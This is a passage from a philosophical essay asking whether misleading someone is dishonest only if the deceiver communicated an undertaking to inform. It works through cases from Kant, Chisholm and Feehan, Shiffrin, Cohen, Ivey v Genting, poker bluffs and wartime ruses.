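Grice's account also leaves a gap, because the condition requires the agent to communicate an intention to produce *accurate* beliefs, while Grice's speaker intends only to produce beliefs. A swindler also wants to be believed, so the fact that Ruth wants Owen to believe something does not by itself give him a reason to believe it. It gives him a reason only if he assumes that she wants him to believe it because she thinks it is true. Several philosophers have tried to say what a speaker does to entitle a listener to assume this.

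### What a speaker gives the hearer

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan explain assertion in terms of *justified expectation*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think you assert something if you state it in conditions that you believe justify the hearer in thinking that you believe it and that you intend to help convince him that you do. A person who says something with a wink, or on stage, states it without asserting it. Mahon's *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying* (2018) gives John Profumo as an example of someone who did make an assertion. In March 1963 he told the House of Commons in a personal statement that there had been "no impropriety whatsoever" in his acquaintance with Christine Keeler. He expected his listeners to think he was being truthful, but he had had an affair with her. Chisholm and Feehan say that lying, unlike other kinds of deception,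 is essentially a breach of faith.

Other philosophers compare assertion to a promise. W. D. Ross wrote in 1930 of an "implicit undertaking not to tell lies", which civilised people seem to give by entering a conversation or by writing books that purport to be history. In *Right and Wrong* (1978), Charles Fried held that each time you assert something, you implicitly promise that it is true, so if you lie, you break the promise as you make it. On his view, you also ask the hearer to believe the assertion on the strength of that promise.

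David Simpson and Paul Faulkner do without the promise. Simpson says that a speaker invokes the hearer's trust by openly presenting herself as believing what she says, which he calls "open sincerity". Faulkner concentrates on why the hearer is supposed to believe it. Ruth could try to convince Owen by letting him listen to the engine, but if she *tells* him that the gearbox is sound, she wants him to believe it because he believes her. Thomas Carson, who holds that liars warrant the truth of what they say, agrees that they invite people to rely on them and betray that trust, but he doesn't think they have to intend to deceive anyone.

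These accounts differ on what the speaker has undertaken. On Fried's account, Ruth promises only that each thing she states is true, so she keeps her promise when she tells Owen that a garage checked the car in March. Faulkner holds that people can tell others things by implying them clearly enough, so he could say she told Owen the garage had found nothing wrong. The communication condition is closer to Faulkner's view here. If you convey that you intend to give someone accurate beliefs and then choose truths that will mislead them, you haven't done what you said you would.

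Kant seems to agree, at least in the *Lectures on Ethics*. He allows equivocation to silence someone who is trying to extort the truth. But he says that if we equivocate after letting people understand that we are expressing our thoughts, we have deceived them, and he calls this a lie.

Kant's own conduct was less strict. In 1794 King Friedrich Wilhelm II threatened to punish him for writing about religion, and Kant promised, "as Your Majesty's loyal subject", not to lecture or publish on religion again. After the king died, Kant resumed publishing on religion and explained that he had chosen the phrase so that the promise would bind him only during the king's lifetime. Sorensen and Proops, in *Kant and the King*, argue that the phrase did not limit the promise in this way. They compare it to "I guarantee, as your devoted fan, that these guitar strings will not break", which still holds if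 the speaker stops being a fan. They conclude that Kant made a lying promise. Even if they are wrong about the phrase, Kant had led the king to expect that he would stop for good, while he meant to stop only for a time. People could not rely on promises if they covered only what the speaker privately meant.

### The argument for the condition

Together these accounts suggest an argument that the forum commenter could have given:

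1. A person who misinforms you is dishonest only if he breaches an undertaking to inform you truthfully.
2. Nobody gives an undertaking without communicating it.
3. So a person who misinforms you without having communicated such an undertaking is not dishonest.

The argument is valid, and it helps explain the case of the man with the luggage, who fooled people who were watching him but had not taken his word for anything. It also explains why people especially resent someone who lies to them. As Simpson says, lying involves a sort of betrayal, and it is hard to betray someone who had no reason to count on you.

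Most of the difficulty is with the first premise. One objection is that we owe other people the truth whether or not we have undertaken to tell it. Fichte, a younger contemporary of Kant's, held an extreme version of this view. According to Sorensen and Proops, he thought that we have a duty to perfect one another and that errors impair people's freedom, so we must correct errors even if we didn't cause them. He counted any intentional deception as a lie, including deception by silence, which would make most tactful people liars. But the objection needs only a much weaker duty not to set out to mislead people, and duties like that don't usually depend on promises. Ruth must not let down Owen's tyres, for example, even though she has never promised not to.

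A supporter of the argument could agree that Ruth has such a duty, and say that breaching it is wrong but not dishonest. A better objection concerns what makes breaching an undertaking dishonest. Suppose Ruth promises on Monday to keep the car for Owen until Friday, but sells it to a richer buyer on Thursday. She has broken her promise and treated Owen badly, but she was dishonest on Monday only if she never meant to keep the car for him. Kant likewise distinguishes in the lectures between a lying promise, which cheats people, and a true promise that the speaker later fails to keep.

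If that is right, the dishonesty lies in giving the undertaking insincerely, presumably because doing so gives people a false idea of what you mean to do. But then the false idea explains the dishonesty, and the undertaking is only one way of producing that idea, which is close to what the wide claim implies. The philosopher Marcus Singer, whom Mahon quotes, made the related objection that explaining the wrongness of lying by the wrongness of breaking promises leaves the latter unexplained. And it is even less plausible that breaking a promise is always wrong, because promises can conflict.

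Simpson's version of the account handles this better because it doesn't reduce lying to promise-breaking. He can say that a liar misrepresents herself while asking for trust, and that asking for trust makes her responsible for what follows. People who draw conclusions from a stranger's luggage do so at their own risk, but a stranger who asks you to take his word takes on some of that risk. This seems right, and it shows that someone who was asked to trust a deceiver has a special complaint. But other victims may still have a complaint, and "dishonest" may still be the right word for people who fool them.

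The premise that undertakings need communicating is much safer, but it leaves open who has to receive the communication. Suppose Ruth sells cars at a market where every seller has promised the organisers to tell customers about known faults. If she hides a known fault from Owen, a customer who has never heard of the promise, she breaks an undertaking to inform him, even though nobody communicated it to him. It seems reasonable to call her dishonest. Supporters of the condition can accept this, since she did communicate her intention to someone, and the condition as the commenter stated it doesn't require that person to be the one she misinforms, but this reading makes the condition easier to meet.

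### How little is enough

For Kant, a speaker seems to undertake to express his mind just by speaking. The word "expressly" suggests that an undertaking requires an announcement, but few liars announce anything first, so this reading would excuse most of them, and Kant can't have wanted that. Shortly after using the word, he asks whether a false statement that harms nobody is a lie. He answers that it is, because "I undertake to express my mind" and then don't do so, and he doesn't mention an announcement.

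Kant does use a more demanding test when he writes about people's legal rights. Wood (2011), in *Kant and the right to lie*, points out that Kant uses "declaration" as a technical term for a statement that others are authorised to rely on, such as testimony under oath, a term in a contract, or a solemn profession of religious faith. A deliberately false declaration is a lie and violates people's rights. Outside such settings, you don't violate people's rights merely by telling them something false, because, in Kant's words, "it is up to them whether they want to believe him or not". This may be a sensible rule about when people can sue, but even for Kant it doesn't settle whether you have behaved well, since he also thought that lying violates a duty to oneself. As a test of honesty it would be far too generous, because Ruth is dishonest when she lies to Owen in her driveway, even though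 he is free to disbelieve her.

On the more charitable reading, ordinary assertion already involves the undertaking, as Fried, Simpson and Faulkner think. Lies then meet the condition, but so does Mary's remark about Valentino's illness, because she offered it as an answer to John's question. So the condition hardly protects people who mislead others in conversation, and mostly excuses conduct like packing luggage and thickening oil.

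Some cases fall in between, because an undertaking to inform is always about something in particular. Suppose Owen asks about the gearbox, and this time Ruth tells him everything. She has also blacked the tyres to hide the cracks, but he doesn't ask about those. Has her frankness about the gearbox conveyed that she means to give him an accurate idea of the whole car? She could reply that she told him nothing about the tyres. That is a poor defence if she knew her frankness would stop him looking, but a better one if she had said at the start that she would discuss only the engine and gearbox. The condition doesn't specify how far an undertaking extends, and people who want to mislead others have good reason to keep this vague.

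### The thief who asks where the money is

A thief takes you by the throat and asks where you keep your money. You say it is in the bank, though it is under the bed. In the *Lectures on Ethics*, Kant says that such an answer is not a lie, because the thief knows you won't tell him the truth if you can help it, and because he has no right to demand it. Only the first reason can matter to the communication condition, which depends on what people have conveyed to each other, not on who has a right to the truth. Chisholm and Feehan also rely on what the thief knows. They think you aren't asserting anything, since you don't believe that he is justified in taking you to be truthful.

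Alan Strudler replies that a thief who is threatening you can have good reason to believe you. Even if you are not trustworthy, you are credible because you fear what he will do if you lie. That is presumably why thieves ask. When you say "It's in the bank", you try to sound as convincing as you can, hoping he will take it for a truthful answer. You have done everything that would normally convey an intention to inform, so you seem to meet the condition.

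If so, it would be better to say that you told a justified lie than that you didn't lie. Fried took this view, and he rejected Chisholm and Feehan's definition at least partly because it didn't count some justified lies as lies. Kant takes it too in another passage of the same lectures. If a man who knows you have money asks whether you have any on you, and you say no, Kant calls this a lie, but one you may use as a "weapon of defence". Bacin points out that you can't hope to deceive this man about the money, since he already knows you have it.

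Suppose a murderer comes to your door looking for your friend. Kenneth Kemp and Thomas Sullivan accept that nothing you tell him could be a lie, because his asking removes any reasonable expectation that you will answer truthfully. But this reasoning applies only if he has been open about what he wants. *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying* mentions Christine Korsgaard's version of the case, in which the murderer hides his purpose and doesn't know that you have guessed it. He expects a truthful answer, so on Chisholm and Feehan's account you lie to him if you say that your friend has gone out. It is odd that whether you are lying should depend on whether the murderer knows you have guessed his purpose, when you would say the same thing to protect your friend either way.

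Kant also thinks that you become a liar if you tell the thief you will give him the truth and then don't. The thief can't complain, since he is a swindler who knows he has no right to the truth, but you have infringed "the rights of humanity". This makes an explicit promise decisive even when you give it to someone who deserves nothing from you. But giving your word might well make a false answer more persuasive, and if you may send the thief to the bank, it is hard to see why you may not do so persuasively. Giving your word makes it more obvious that you lied, but it doesn't seem to make you a worse person.

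### The liar whom nobody trusts

Carson objects that under Chisholm and Feehan's definition, a notorious liar can't lie to people who she knows distrust her. Suppose Ruth has sold bad cars to half the village and knows that everyone knows it. She tells Owen's uncle that the gearbox is sound, faintly hoping he will believe her. She doesn't think he would be justified in believing her, so by their definition she isn't asserting anything and can't be lying.

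Carson calls this result odd and unacceptable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that his own definition leads to it too. Carson thinks it makes sense to guarantee a statement only if you are inviting or influencing people to believe it. If his cynical negotiators guarantee nothing to each other, then by the same reasoning Ruth guarantees nothing to the uncle.

We can resolve this by distinguishing asking for trust from having any right to expect it. Simpson says that a speaker can invoke someone's trust without gaining it. Similarly, a man with no money can guarantee a friend's loan, though the bank would be foolish to accept. Ruth is asking the uncle to take her word, which is dishonest even if he laughs at her. The negotiators differ because neither is asking the other to take the figures as true. They share an understanding about how to treat what they say, whereas the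 uncle merely distrusts Ruth, and she would be glad if he trusted her.

Whether someone is asking for trust has to depend on how she presents herself, not on her secret plan. The encyclopedia describes a case of Glen Newey's in which Sarah wants Andrew to buy shares in Cadbury, and so wants him to believe that Kraft is about to bid for the company. Andrew doesn't trust her, but he does trust her accomplice Charlie, who tells him that the bid is coming and that Sarah thinks it isn't. Sarah then tells Andrew that Kraft is about to bid. She wants him to conclude that she is trying to fool him and has told him the truth by mistake.

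Simpson would say that Sarah only *pretends* to invoke Andrew's trust, since her plan depends on his not trusting her, and so she isn't lying. That may be right about the word "lie", but it would be ridiculous to deny that she is dishonest just because her scheme was so devious. She spoke to Andrew exactly as someone who meant to inform him would, and that should count as communicating the intention under the communication condition.

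### Contexts in which nobody promises the truth

The negotiators' shared understanding is an example of something Seana Shiffrin discusses more generally in *Speech Matters* (2014). She thinks we are normally entitled to presume that speakers believe what they assert. In some contexts there is good reason to suspend that presumption, and a false statement is then not a lie. An actor on stage, for example, has not undertaken to tell the audience the truth. Shiffrin says much the same about polite formulas. People who use them say "just what etiquette demands", and the encyclopedia quotes her as calling these "falsifications but not lies".

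For Shiffrin, the presumption is suspended only if there is a justification for suspending it, one that is in principle available to the people involved. The fact that nobody expects the truth is not enough, so Ruth can't give herself permission to lie by acquiring a bad reputation. Shiffrin's view also better explains the case of the murderer at the door. He has no claim on your help in finding his victim, so the presumption doesn't protect him on that subject, however well he hides his purpose. But it isn't suspended for everything you might say to him.

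This is attractive, but it changes the communication condition a great deal. Whether a suspension is justified is a moral question, and you can't answer it just by looking at what people have communicated. The change also reverses the burden of proof. Under the communication condition, speakers are innocent until they have undertaken to inform someone, while on Shiffrin's view an assertion comes with a presumption of truthfulness unless there is a good reason to suspend it.

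Jennifer Saul's example of people forced to praise a totalitarian government is harder to classify. Saul first suggests that such statements may stop being real lies, because everyone knows that they are false and that the state requires them. But she then says it isn't clear whether the speakers are guaranteeing the truth of what they say. Her hesitation is understandable, because in a real dictatorship some listeners are children and some are true believers, and a speaker often can't tell who is pretending.

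### Announcing that you may mislead

If a context can suspend the presumption, perhaps a speaker can too. Suppose Ruth tells Owen, "I should warn you that I may mislead you about this car," and then says that the gearbox is sound. The communication condition seems to exempt her, since she has expressly said that she might not be trying to give him accurate beliefs. The psychologist Aldert Vrij's definition of lying, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, makes a similar exception by requiring the attempt to create a false belief to be "without forewarning".

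A warning that nobody else can perceive doesn't count. A child who crosses his fingers behind his back has still told his mother that he brushed his teeth. A wink counts if the other person sees and understands it. Ruth's warning is more like a wink, but it applies to everything she says afterwards, and Owen can't tell which of her statements to disregard. He may also forget the warning, or take it for a joke or a sign of unusual candour.

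Ruth can also cancel her own warning. If Owen looks doubtful and she says, "No, honestly, the gearbox is fine," she has asked him to trust her after all, like Kant's victim who tells the thief that he will now speak the truth. Arguably, any plain assertion does this to some extent. If Owen had fully heeded the warning, telling him that the gearbox was sound would achieve nothing. Ruth presumably says it because she expects it to work despite the warning.

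That argument goes a little too far, because a buyer who knows a seller's policy can still learn from what she says. Suppose Ruth tells every buyer, "I praise all my good cars and half of the bad ones," and then praises a bad one. The buyer's belief about the car becomes less accurate, but she told him how often she praises bad cars, and he took that into account. Calling her dishonest seems as harsh as calling the prosecutor dishonest when the judge knew his methods. Ruth's announcement excuses more than a vague warning would because the buyer can use it to interpret her praise. The announcement must also be true, just as Eliezer Yudkowsky's meta-honesty requires people to be honest about when they would lie.

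Being able to allow for a warning is different from agreeing to its terms. The seventeenth-century jurist Hugo Grotius thought that telling untruths to someone who has given "express Consent" to hear them isn't lying, because lying violates a person's right to judge freely and he has given that right up. A man who asks his friends to try to fool him on his birthday has consented in this way. Owen doesn't consent to anything by hearing Ruth's warning, but he does accept the risk if he could easily buy a car from someone else and stays to listen to her anyway. He hasn't really accepted it if hers is the only car for sale in the village and he needs one by Monday.

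## False clues, disguises and bluffs

Ruth's warning was a problem only because she then told Owen the gearbox was sound. Many deceivers tell their victims nothing. In Grice's example, a man leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. He doesn't want the detective to think anybody is trying to inform him, so the communication condition implies that he isn't dishonest. That sounds like a mistake, but hardly anyone calls poker players or generals dishonest when they mislead people without claiming to inform them.

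### Evidence that nobody vouches for

In most non-verbal deception, the deceiver supplies evidence and leaves the victim to interpret it. Suppose a man is suing a bus company over an injured leg, and he fakes a limp whenever the company's investigator is watching. He tells no lie, because a faked limp isn't a statement by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's test. The investigator is watching because he doesn't trust the man, and he relies only on the generalisation that people who limp are usually hurt.

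Pruss (2001), in *Lying, Deception and Kant*, makes the same point with another handkerchief example. A woman running from a murderer comes to a crossroads. She drops her handkerchief and leaves footprints on the left-hand road, then takes the right-hand road, careful to leave no tracks. If the murderer follows the false trail, he is relying on the rule that footprints usually mean someone has walked there, and he would have no right to feel betrayed. Pruss thinks lying is wrong both because the liar intends someone to hold a false belief and because she invites trust that she plans to betray. The woman's trick has only the first fault, and the danger she is in excuses it.

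Some disguises do invite trust. The encyclopedia groups wearing a police uniform with wigs and faked limps, but people wear uniforms so that others will know who they are. A man who puts one on and waves down a car is openly presenting himself as a policeman and expects the driver to stop for that reason. Alexander and Sherwin allow that a lie can be a non-verbal statement, and this may be one. Even if it isn't, he seems to meet the communication condition. A man in a wig is different, because he hopes nobody will realise he is showing them anything.

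Staged conversations are harder to classify. The encyclopedia reports that Glen Newey distinguishes the ways a third person can hear what two people say. An eavesdropper listens without their knowledge. Sometimes all three know that the third person is listening, and the speaker may or may not intend the words for him as well. In a *bogus disclosure*, the two speakers know that he is listening but he doesn't know that they know, as when the criminals mention a midnight pick-up to fool the FBI. Newey counts this as lying because his definition includes false statements made in the hearing of the person the speaker wants to deceive.

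The same trick is easier to judge without the criminals. Suppose Owen is waiting in Ruth's kitchen, and she knows he can hear her in the hall. She picks up the phone, pretends to call someone and says, "I'll be sorry to see it go. The gearbox has never missed a beat." Owen may believe this more readily than if she had told him directly, because he thinks she has no reason to deceive the person on the line. She hasn't invited him to rely on her, and there is no one else she could have invited. So the communication condition implies that she isn't dishonest, though she would be if she said the same words to him directly. A supporter could answer that she acted exactly like someone informing a friend. But she communicated nothing to any friend, and she gave Owen false evidence, like the thickened oil.

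### The parity argument

Comparing the hall with the kitchen suggests a general argument against the condition. Suppose the man with the handkerchief is the murderer.

1. If he tells the detective that the handkerchief's owner did it, he is dishonest.
2. If he plants the handkerchief instead, he has the same aim, and if he succeeds he causes the same false belief and the same harm.
3. If two acts have the same aim and cause the same false belief and the same harm, either both are dishonest or neither is.
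4. So he is dishonest if he plants the handkerchief.

Supporters of the condition will reject the third premise, and Pruss's account gives them a reason. The lie invites trust and the handkerchief doesn't, which might matter. On his account, however, this difference adds a second wrong to the lie, and both acts still share the first. The condition holds only if "dishonest" refers to the second wrong alone. The student who denies cheating to a dean who knows the truth may show that misusing an assertion is enough for dishonesty, but not that it is necessary.

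When the dishonesty begins also matters. Suppose the detective overlooks the handkerchief. The murderer, who has joined the search, picks it up and says, "I found this by the wall." This is true, and he is openly offering the handkerchief as evidence, so he meets the condition. Its supporters have to say that he became dishonest only then, and not the night before, when he crept out to plant it. It is more natural to say that he had been dishonest since the night before and that his first attempt had failed.

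### Whether the deceiver commits some other wrong

A better reply is that these people have done something else wrong. The murderer is framing an innocent man, and the man with the limp is trying to get money he isn't owed. We can condemn them for that without deciding whether they are dishonest. Perhaps we call them dishonest because we are indignant.

To test this, we need a deceiver who does nothing else wrong. Suppose a man takes the cable car up a mountain to meet friends who have walked. He rubs mud on his boots and splashes water on his face so that they will think he walked too. He takes nothing from them and does them almost no harm. Yet a friend who found his cable-car ticket might well call this dishonest, if only mildly. Supporters of the condition could say that turning up in muddy boots amounts to telling people you have walked. But then a quiet gearbox would amount to telling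 Owen that it is sound, and the condition would exclude hardly anything.

The other wrong might also be manipulation. Cohen distinguishes manipulating people into false beliefs from deceiving them. In his examples, a drug company knows that people associate blue with calm, so it makes its tranquillisers blue, and buyers think they are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange pills. A woman selling her house makes it smell of pine because she has read that buyers will then overvalue it. One shop announces a three percent surcharge for paying by credit card, while its neighbour describes the same prices as a discount for cash and seems cheaper. Cohen thinks that none of these sellers deceives anyone. Pills have to be some colour, and blue is neither true nor false. In his view, a deceiver gives false information to someone whose judgement may be working well, whereas these sellers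 give no false information but impair people's judgement. He adds that there is always a reason against deceiving people, but often none against manipulating them, as when someone waits for a good moment to ask a favour.

This does little to support the condition. The planted handkerchief, the limp and the muddy boots are all false information, and they might fool a careful observer who would have ignored the smell of pine. Cohen himself counts packing luggage to suggest a journey as deception, because people normally take it to mean that you are leaving. He says the same about concealing a defect in a house, which is much like thickening the oil. His theory fits the handkerchief less well, because he also requires a deceiver to communicate a falsehood, and it isn't obvious that someone who seems to have dropped a handkerchief by accident has communicated anything.

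An act can also be both manipulative and deceptive. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, argues that the two categories partly overlap. Some manipulation is open, as when a mother makes her daughter feel guilty about a trivial decision and it works even though the daughter sees what she is doing. Cohen is arguing against Radim Bělohrad, who thinks that manipulators always hide their intentions and so always deceive, and against Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville, who define deception as covert manipulation. On all three views, someone who has manipulated you may also have deceived you.

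These examples are more awkward for the wide claim. The drug company chose blue over orange because buyers would overrate the blue pills, so the claim seems to imply that the company is dishonest. One defence is to apply the claim only to people who supply or withhold evidence, the same restriction that excluded the man who drugs someone into believing in vampires. This works for the smell of pine, which isn't evidence of what a house is worth. But the shop's sign is accurate evidence about its prices, so supporters of the claim must either accept that the shopkeeper is slightly dishonest or exempt people who exploit only a reader's carelessness. The second option is risky, because swindlers exploit carelessness too.

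### Promises and beneficence

People often think the rule against lying is very strict and the rule against other deception is looser. Pallikkathayil (2019), in *The Truth About Deception*, proposes that the duty not to lie resembles the duty to keep promises, while the duty not to deceive resembles beneficence, the duty to help others. You owe a promise to a particular person, and normally only that person can release you from it. Beneficence leaves you more choice about whom to help, when and how much. This view fits the case of the woman at the crossroads, who has every reason not to help the murderer find out where she went.

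The proposal lets supporters of the condition say that telling the detective a lie differs in kind from planting a handkerchief. But the comparison with beneficence makes planting evidence sound too mild. Someone who gives nothing to one charity can make up for it by giving to another, but Ruth can't make up for thickening the oil by being especially helpful to her next three customers.

One could answer that beneficence includes a duty not to harm people. Fehige and Wessels, in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, argue that causing a false belief is often wrong in itself if we have any duty to further people's welfare or avoid harming them, and if getting what one wants is part of welfare. People want not to have false beliefs, and not only because of their consequences. If Owen has this desire, Ruth harms him as soon as he believes that the gearbox is sound, even if it never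 fails. This makes the duty much stricter, but it also explains why the duty can lapse, since someone who plays poker presumably doesn't mind if the other players fool him about their cards.

Cohen draws the main moral line elsewhere. He thinks that not communicating falsehoods is a negative duty, a duty to refrain from doing something to people, and that it covers deception as well as lying. Protecting people from their own poor judgement is at most a positive duty, a duty to do something for them. This seems the better account of the handkerchief, because the murderer only has to leave the scene alone for the detective to avoid the mistake.

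### What the court decided in Ivey v Genting

In August 2012 a professional gambler named Ivey won about £7.7 million playing Punto Banco at Crockfords, a London casino. Punto Banco is a form of baccarat that is normally pure chance. The croupier deals cards to two positions, called "player" and "banker", and gamblers bet on which will come closer to nine. The casino usually has an advantage of a little over 1%. But the first card always goes to "player", and a gambler who knows whether it is a seven, eight or nine has an advantage of about 6.5% over the casino.

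The pattern on the backs of the cards was off-centre by less than a millimetre, so a sharp-eyed player could tell one long edge from the other. This was useless unless the high cards faced one way and the rest faced the other. Ivey's partner, Cheung Yin Sun, asked the croupier to turn the cards one way if she called them good and the other way if she didn't. She said it was to "change luck", and Ivey said anything that changed the luck was fine with him. Casinos happily agree to requests like this because they profit from gamblers who believe in lucky charms. The croupier turned the cards as Sun asked for about eighty rounds. Ivey then asked to keep the same cards, saying he had won with them, and a machine shuffled them without turning any round. Earlier in the evening, he had bet on "player" twelve times with symmetrical cards, and a high card had come up once. On one later run through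 the sorted cards, he bet on "player" nineteen times and was right about the first card seventeen times.

Crockfords refused to pay and Ivey sued. The trial judge found that Ivey sincerely believed he hadn't cheated, but ruled against him. Both sides accepted that the betting contract included an implied term against cheating, and Ivey's lawyer argued that nobody can cheat without being dishonest. Lord Hughes (2017), in *Ivey (Appellant) v Genting Casinos (UK) Ltd t/a Crockfords (Respondent)*, rejected this argument, and the other four Supreme Court judges agreed. A runner who trips a rival is certainly cheating, but people might not call him dishonest. Cheating normally means deliberately acting to gain an advantage that is improper given the nature and rules of the game. Punto Banco depends on cards that nobody can predict, and Ivey had taken steps "to fix the deck", which was enough to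 decide the case.

The court therefore didn't need to decide whether Ivey was dishonest, but Hughes still discussed the test for dishonesty. Since R v Ghosh in 1982, juries in criminal cases could find a defendant dishonest only if he must have realised that ordinary honest people would think his conduct dishonest. Hughes objected that this favours people with warped standards. He mentioned a man named Gilks, who was paid by a bookmaker by mistake and kept the money because he thought bookmakers, unlike grocers, were fair game. Under the test that Hughes approved, a court first establishes what the person knew or believed about the facts, and then judges his conduct by the standards of ordinary decent people, whether or not he shares them. Hughes added that if the question had arisen, the better view would have been that Ivey was dishonest.

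The case is not a pure example of deception without communication, because Sun told the croupier that she wanted to change the luck. People normally take the reason given for a request to be the real one, so a supporter of the condition can agree that she was dishonest. But Hughes gave his own parity argument that Ivey cheated. Nobody would doubt it if Ivey had secretly rearranged the cards himself, and he got the same result by using a croupier who didn't know what she was doing. The legal test for dishonesty doesn't require an offer to inform anyone either. This is only modest evidence about the everyday word "dishonest", since lawyers also apply the test to theft, where the victim may have no false beliefs.

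### Bluffs, feints and ruses

The trial judge in Ivey's case didn't think pretending to be superstitious was cheating in itself. He compared it to a good poker player pretending to be a fool. Hughes thought a bridge player may lead an unusual card to mislead her opponents about her hand, because this is part of the game. The wide claim seems to imply that both players are dishonest.

A bluff can make even experienced players less accurate, so it is no defence to say that they allow for bluffs. Similarly, a buyer who knows how often a seller praises bad cars can still be misled about one of them. Suppose Ana has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability, and there is £100 in the pot. She can bet another £100, and Ben can match it or give up. Her best strategy is to bet on every strong hand and half of the worthless ones, so a third of her bets are bluffs. Ben then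 gains nothing on average by matching her bet, since he loses £100 two times in three and wins £200 one time in three. Even if he knows all this, his credence that her hand is strong rises from 1/2 to 2/3 when she bets. If she is bluffing, she has made him less accurate, and she did so to get him to give up.

Ana's silence doesn't matter either. In a friendly game she could say "I've got the ace", and nobody would think her more dishonest than if she had simply bet. She is excused because Ben agreed to play a game with bluffing in it and can bluff her in return. He didn't agree to marked cards, and marking them would still be cheating even if everyone at the table suspected it. So known rules and real acceptance matter more than what people expect. Players also can't extend the rules by themselves, as Ivey tried to do when he described his method as legitimate gamesmanship.

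Football provides an even closer comparison. A winger drops his shoulder to send a defender the wrong way, and later falls over clutching his ankle although nobody has touched him. Both times he makes a false movement without asserting anything, but people admire the feint and call the dive dishonest. The defender has accepted that opponents will try to fool him, whereas the referee isn't an opponent and needs to know what happened. The communication condition doesn't distinguish the feint from the dive unless falling over counts as telling the referee something.

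It is less plausible that enemies in war have consented to anything. In 1943 British intelligence put a corpse dressed as a Royal Marines officer into the sea off Spain, carrying letters suggesting that the Allies would invade Greece and not Sicily. This was another staged disclosure, since the letters were addressed to British commanders but meant for the Germans. Few people would call a German general dishonest for building dummy tanks, so the excuse for the British ruse is probably not just that it was used against Nazi Germany. The two sides were openly enemies, and the customs of war allowed ruses.

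The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977, limits deception even in war. It permits camouflage, decoys and misinformation, but prohibits killing, injuring or capturing enemies by perfidy, which means inviting them to trust that the law of war protects someone, with the intention of betraying that trust. Pretending to surrender is an example. This rule is very close to the communication condition, which suggests that the condition works best between declared enemies, who, unlike Ruth and Owen, can expect little else from one another.

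A surprise party has a different excuse. Nadia's friends tell her that they will be away on Saturday, and then hide in her flat. They meet the communication condition because they have asserted something they know to be false, so that condition can't explain why they aren't dishonest. Nadia hasn't agreed to this, but they have good reason to think she won't mind, and they will tell her the truth within hours. People can easily abuse this excuse. A doctor who hides a diagnosis may also feel sure that his patient would thank him. The excuse depends on whether the other person really would accept the deception, which Nadia's friends will soon find out.

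Carson's two negotiators excuse each other because both understand how far to trust "That is the highest I can go." The understanding is narrow. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, lawyers may not make false statements of material fact, though a statement about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily doesn't count as one. The students in Rogers and colleagues' land sale knew they were negotiating, but still rated the palterer low on honesty. The understanding also has to be mutual, so an experienced dealer can't rely on it with someone buying his first car.

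### An exception for the wide claim

Most of these cases suggest the same exception. Aiming to make people's beliefs less accurate is not dishonest if they have accepted being misled in that way, or would accept it once they knew. They can accept it explicitly, or by joining an activity whose rules they know.

The wide claim with this exception differs from the communication condition, though they may look the same because people who accept bluffing haven't undertaken to tell each other the truth. Under the condition, misleading someone isn't dishonest unless the deceiver has offered to inform somebody, whereas under the wide claim with this exception, it is dishonest unless the victim has accepted being misled. The two rules can therefore give different results when there is neither an offer nor an acceptance, and when there are both.

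| Case | Offer to inform | Acceptance by the person misled | Communication condition | Wide claim with the exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's fake phone call | No | No | Not dishonest | Dishonest |
| Ana's silent bluff | No | Yes | Not dishonest | Not dishonest |
| The lie to Nadia about Saturday | Yes | She would accept it | Possibly dishonest | Not dishonest |
| The false trail at the crossroads | No | No | Not dishonest | Dishonest |

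The wide claim does better on the first and third cases, but the fourth is a problem for it, because the murderer hasn't agreed to anything. Its supporters could say that the woman was dishonest and right to be. That keeps the claim simple, but most people would hesitate to call her dishonest at all.

Otherwise they need a second exception for defending people against a wrongdoer. Like the first, it doesn't depend on whether anyone has asserted anything. The encyclopedia mentions a householder who thinks there may be burglars downstairs and shouts that he is bringing his rifle, though he doesn't have one. He says something false in order to be believed, yet he seems no more dishonest than the woman. Pruss shows how someone could disagree. Since the false trail also deprives the murderer of the truth, a person who allows it but forbids every lie isn't ranking truth above life. She is ranking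 life below keeping faith with anyone whose trust she has asked for, though most people would still allow the householder's bluff.

If the list of exceptions grew until it exempted everyone whose victim had no fair complaint, the wide claim would imply only that misleading people is dishonest when it is objectionable. We would then have to decide whether Ruth had wronged Owen before we could call her dishonest. Two fairly definite exceptions don't go that far. Supporters of the condition could reply that, outside games and wars, we have all tacitly undertaken not to plant false evidence. They would then get the right answer about the handkerchief, but they would have to count this undertaking as communicated even though nobody conveyed it.

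Neither exception clearly covers the man in the wig. He wants people to think he has hair, they haven't agreed to be fooled about it, and he isn't defending himself against a crime. One could argue that everyone accepts that others manage their appearance. This is roughly true of wigs, but less so when a man wears one to a first date. Cohen suggests a different reason for leniency. Much everyday manipulation makes us less transparent to others, and we would lose a good deal of our privacy without it. On that view, the wig is excusable because it covers something he is entitled to keep to himself.

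## Withholding and concealing information

Most secrets are easier to keep than that of the man in the wig, because they only require saying nothing. The insurance buyer may have done no more than that. He planned to bring about the event he was insuring against, and he didn't tell the company. Suppose for now that the application form had no question about his plans, so he told no lie.

### Kinds of silence

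Suppose Ruth is selling Owen a car. She can withhold information about it in several ways, some more suspicious than others. In one case, the timing belt is due for replacement, which will cost a few hundred pounds. Owen has never heard of timing belts, and Ruth doesn't tell him that this one needs replacing. Unless he vaguely assumes that no big bills are coming, he has no false belief about the belt, and she has just left him ignorant.

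Owen does have a false belief about the car's history. He remarks that it's nice to buy from a first owner. Ruth is the fourth, but she smiles and says nothing. She didn't cause his mistake, and many philosophers would say that letting it continue isn't deception. But people usually correct a remark like that if it is wrong, so staying silent, as Ruth does, tends to give the speaker new evidence that he is right.

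If Ruth takes the garage's report out of the glove box before Owen arrives, she is concealing the fault, not just withholding it, because she has acted to stop him from finding out. On the wide claim, all this conduct is dishonest if she chose it to keep him badly informed. Under the communication condition, it is not dishonest unless she has conveyed that she means to inform him, and her smile may have conveyed that.

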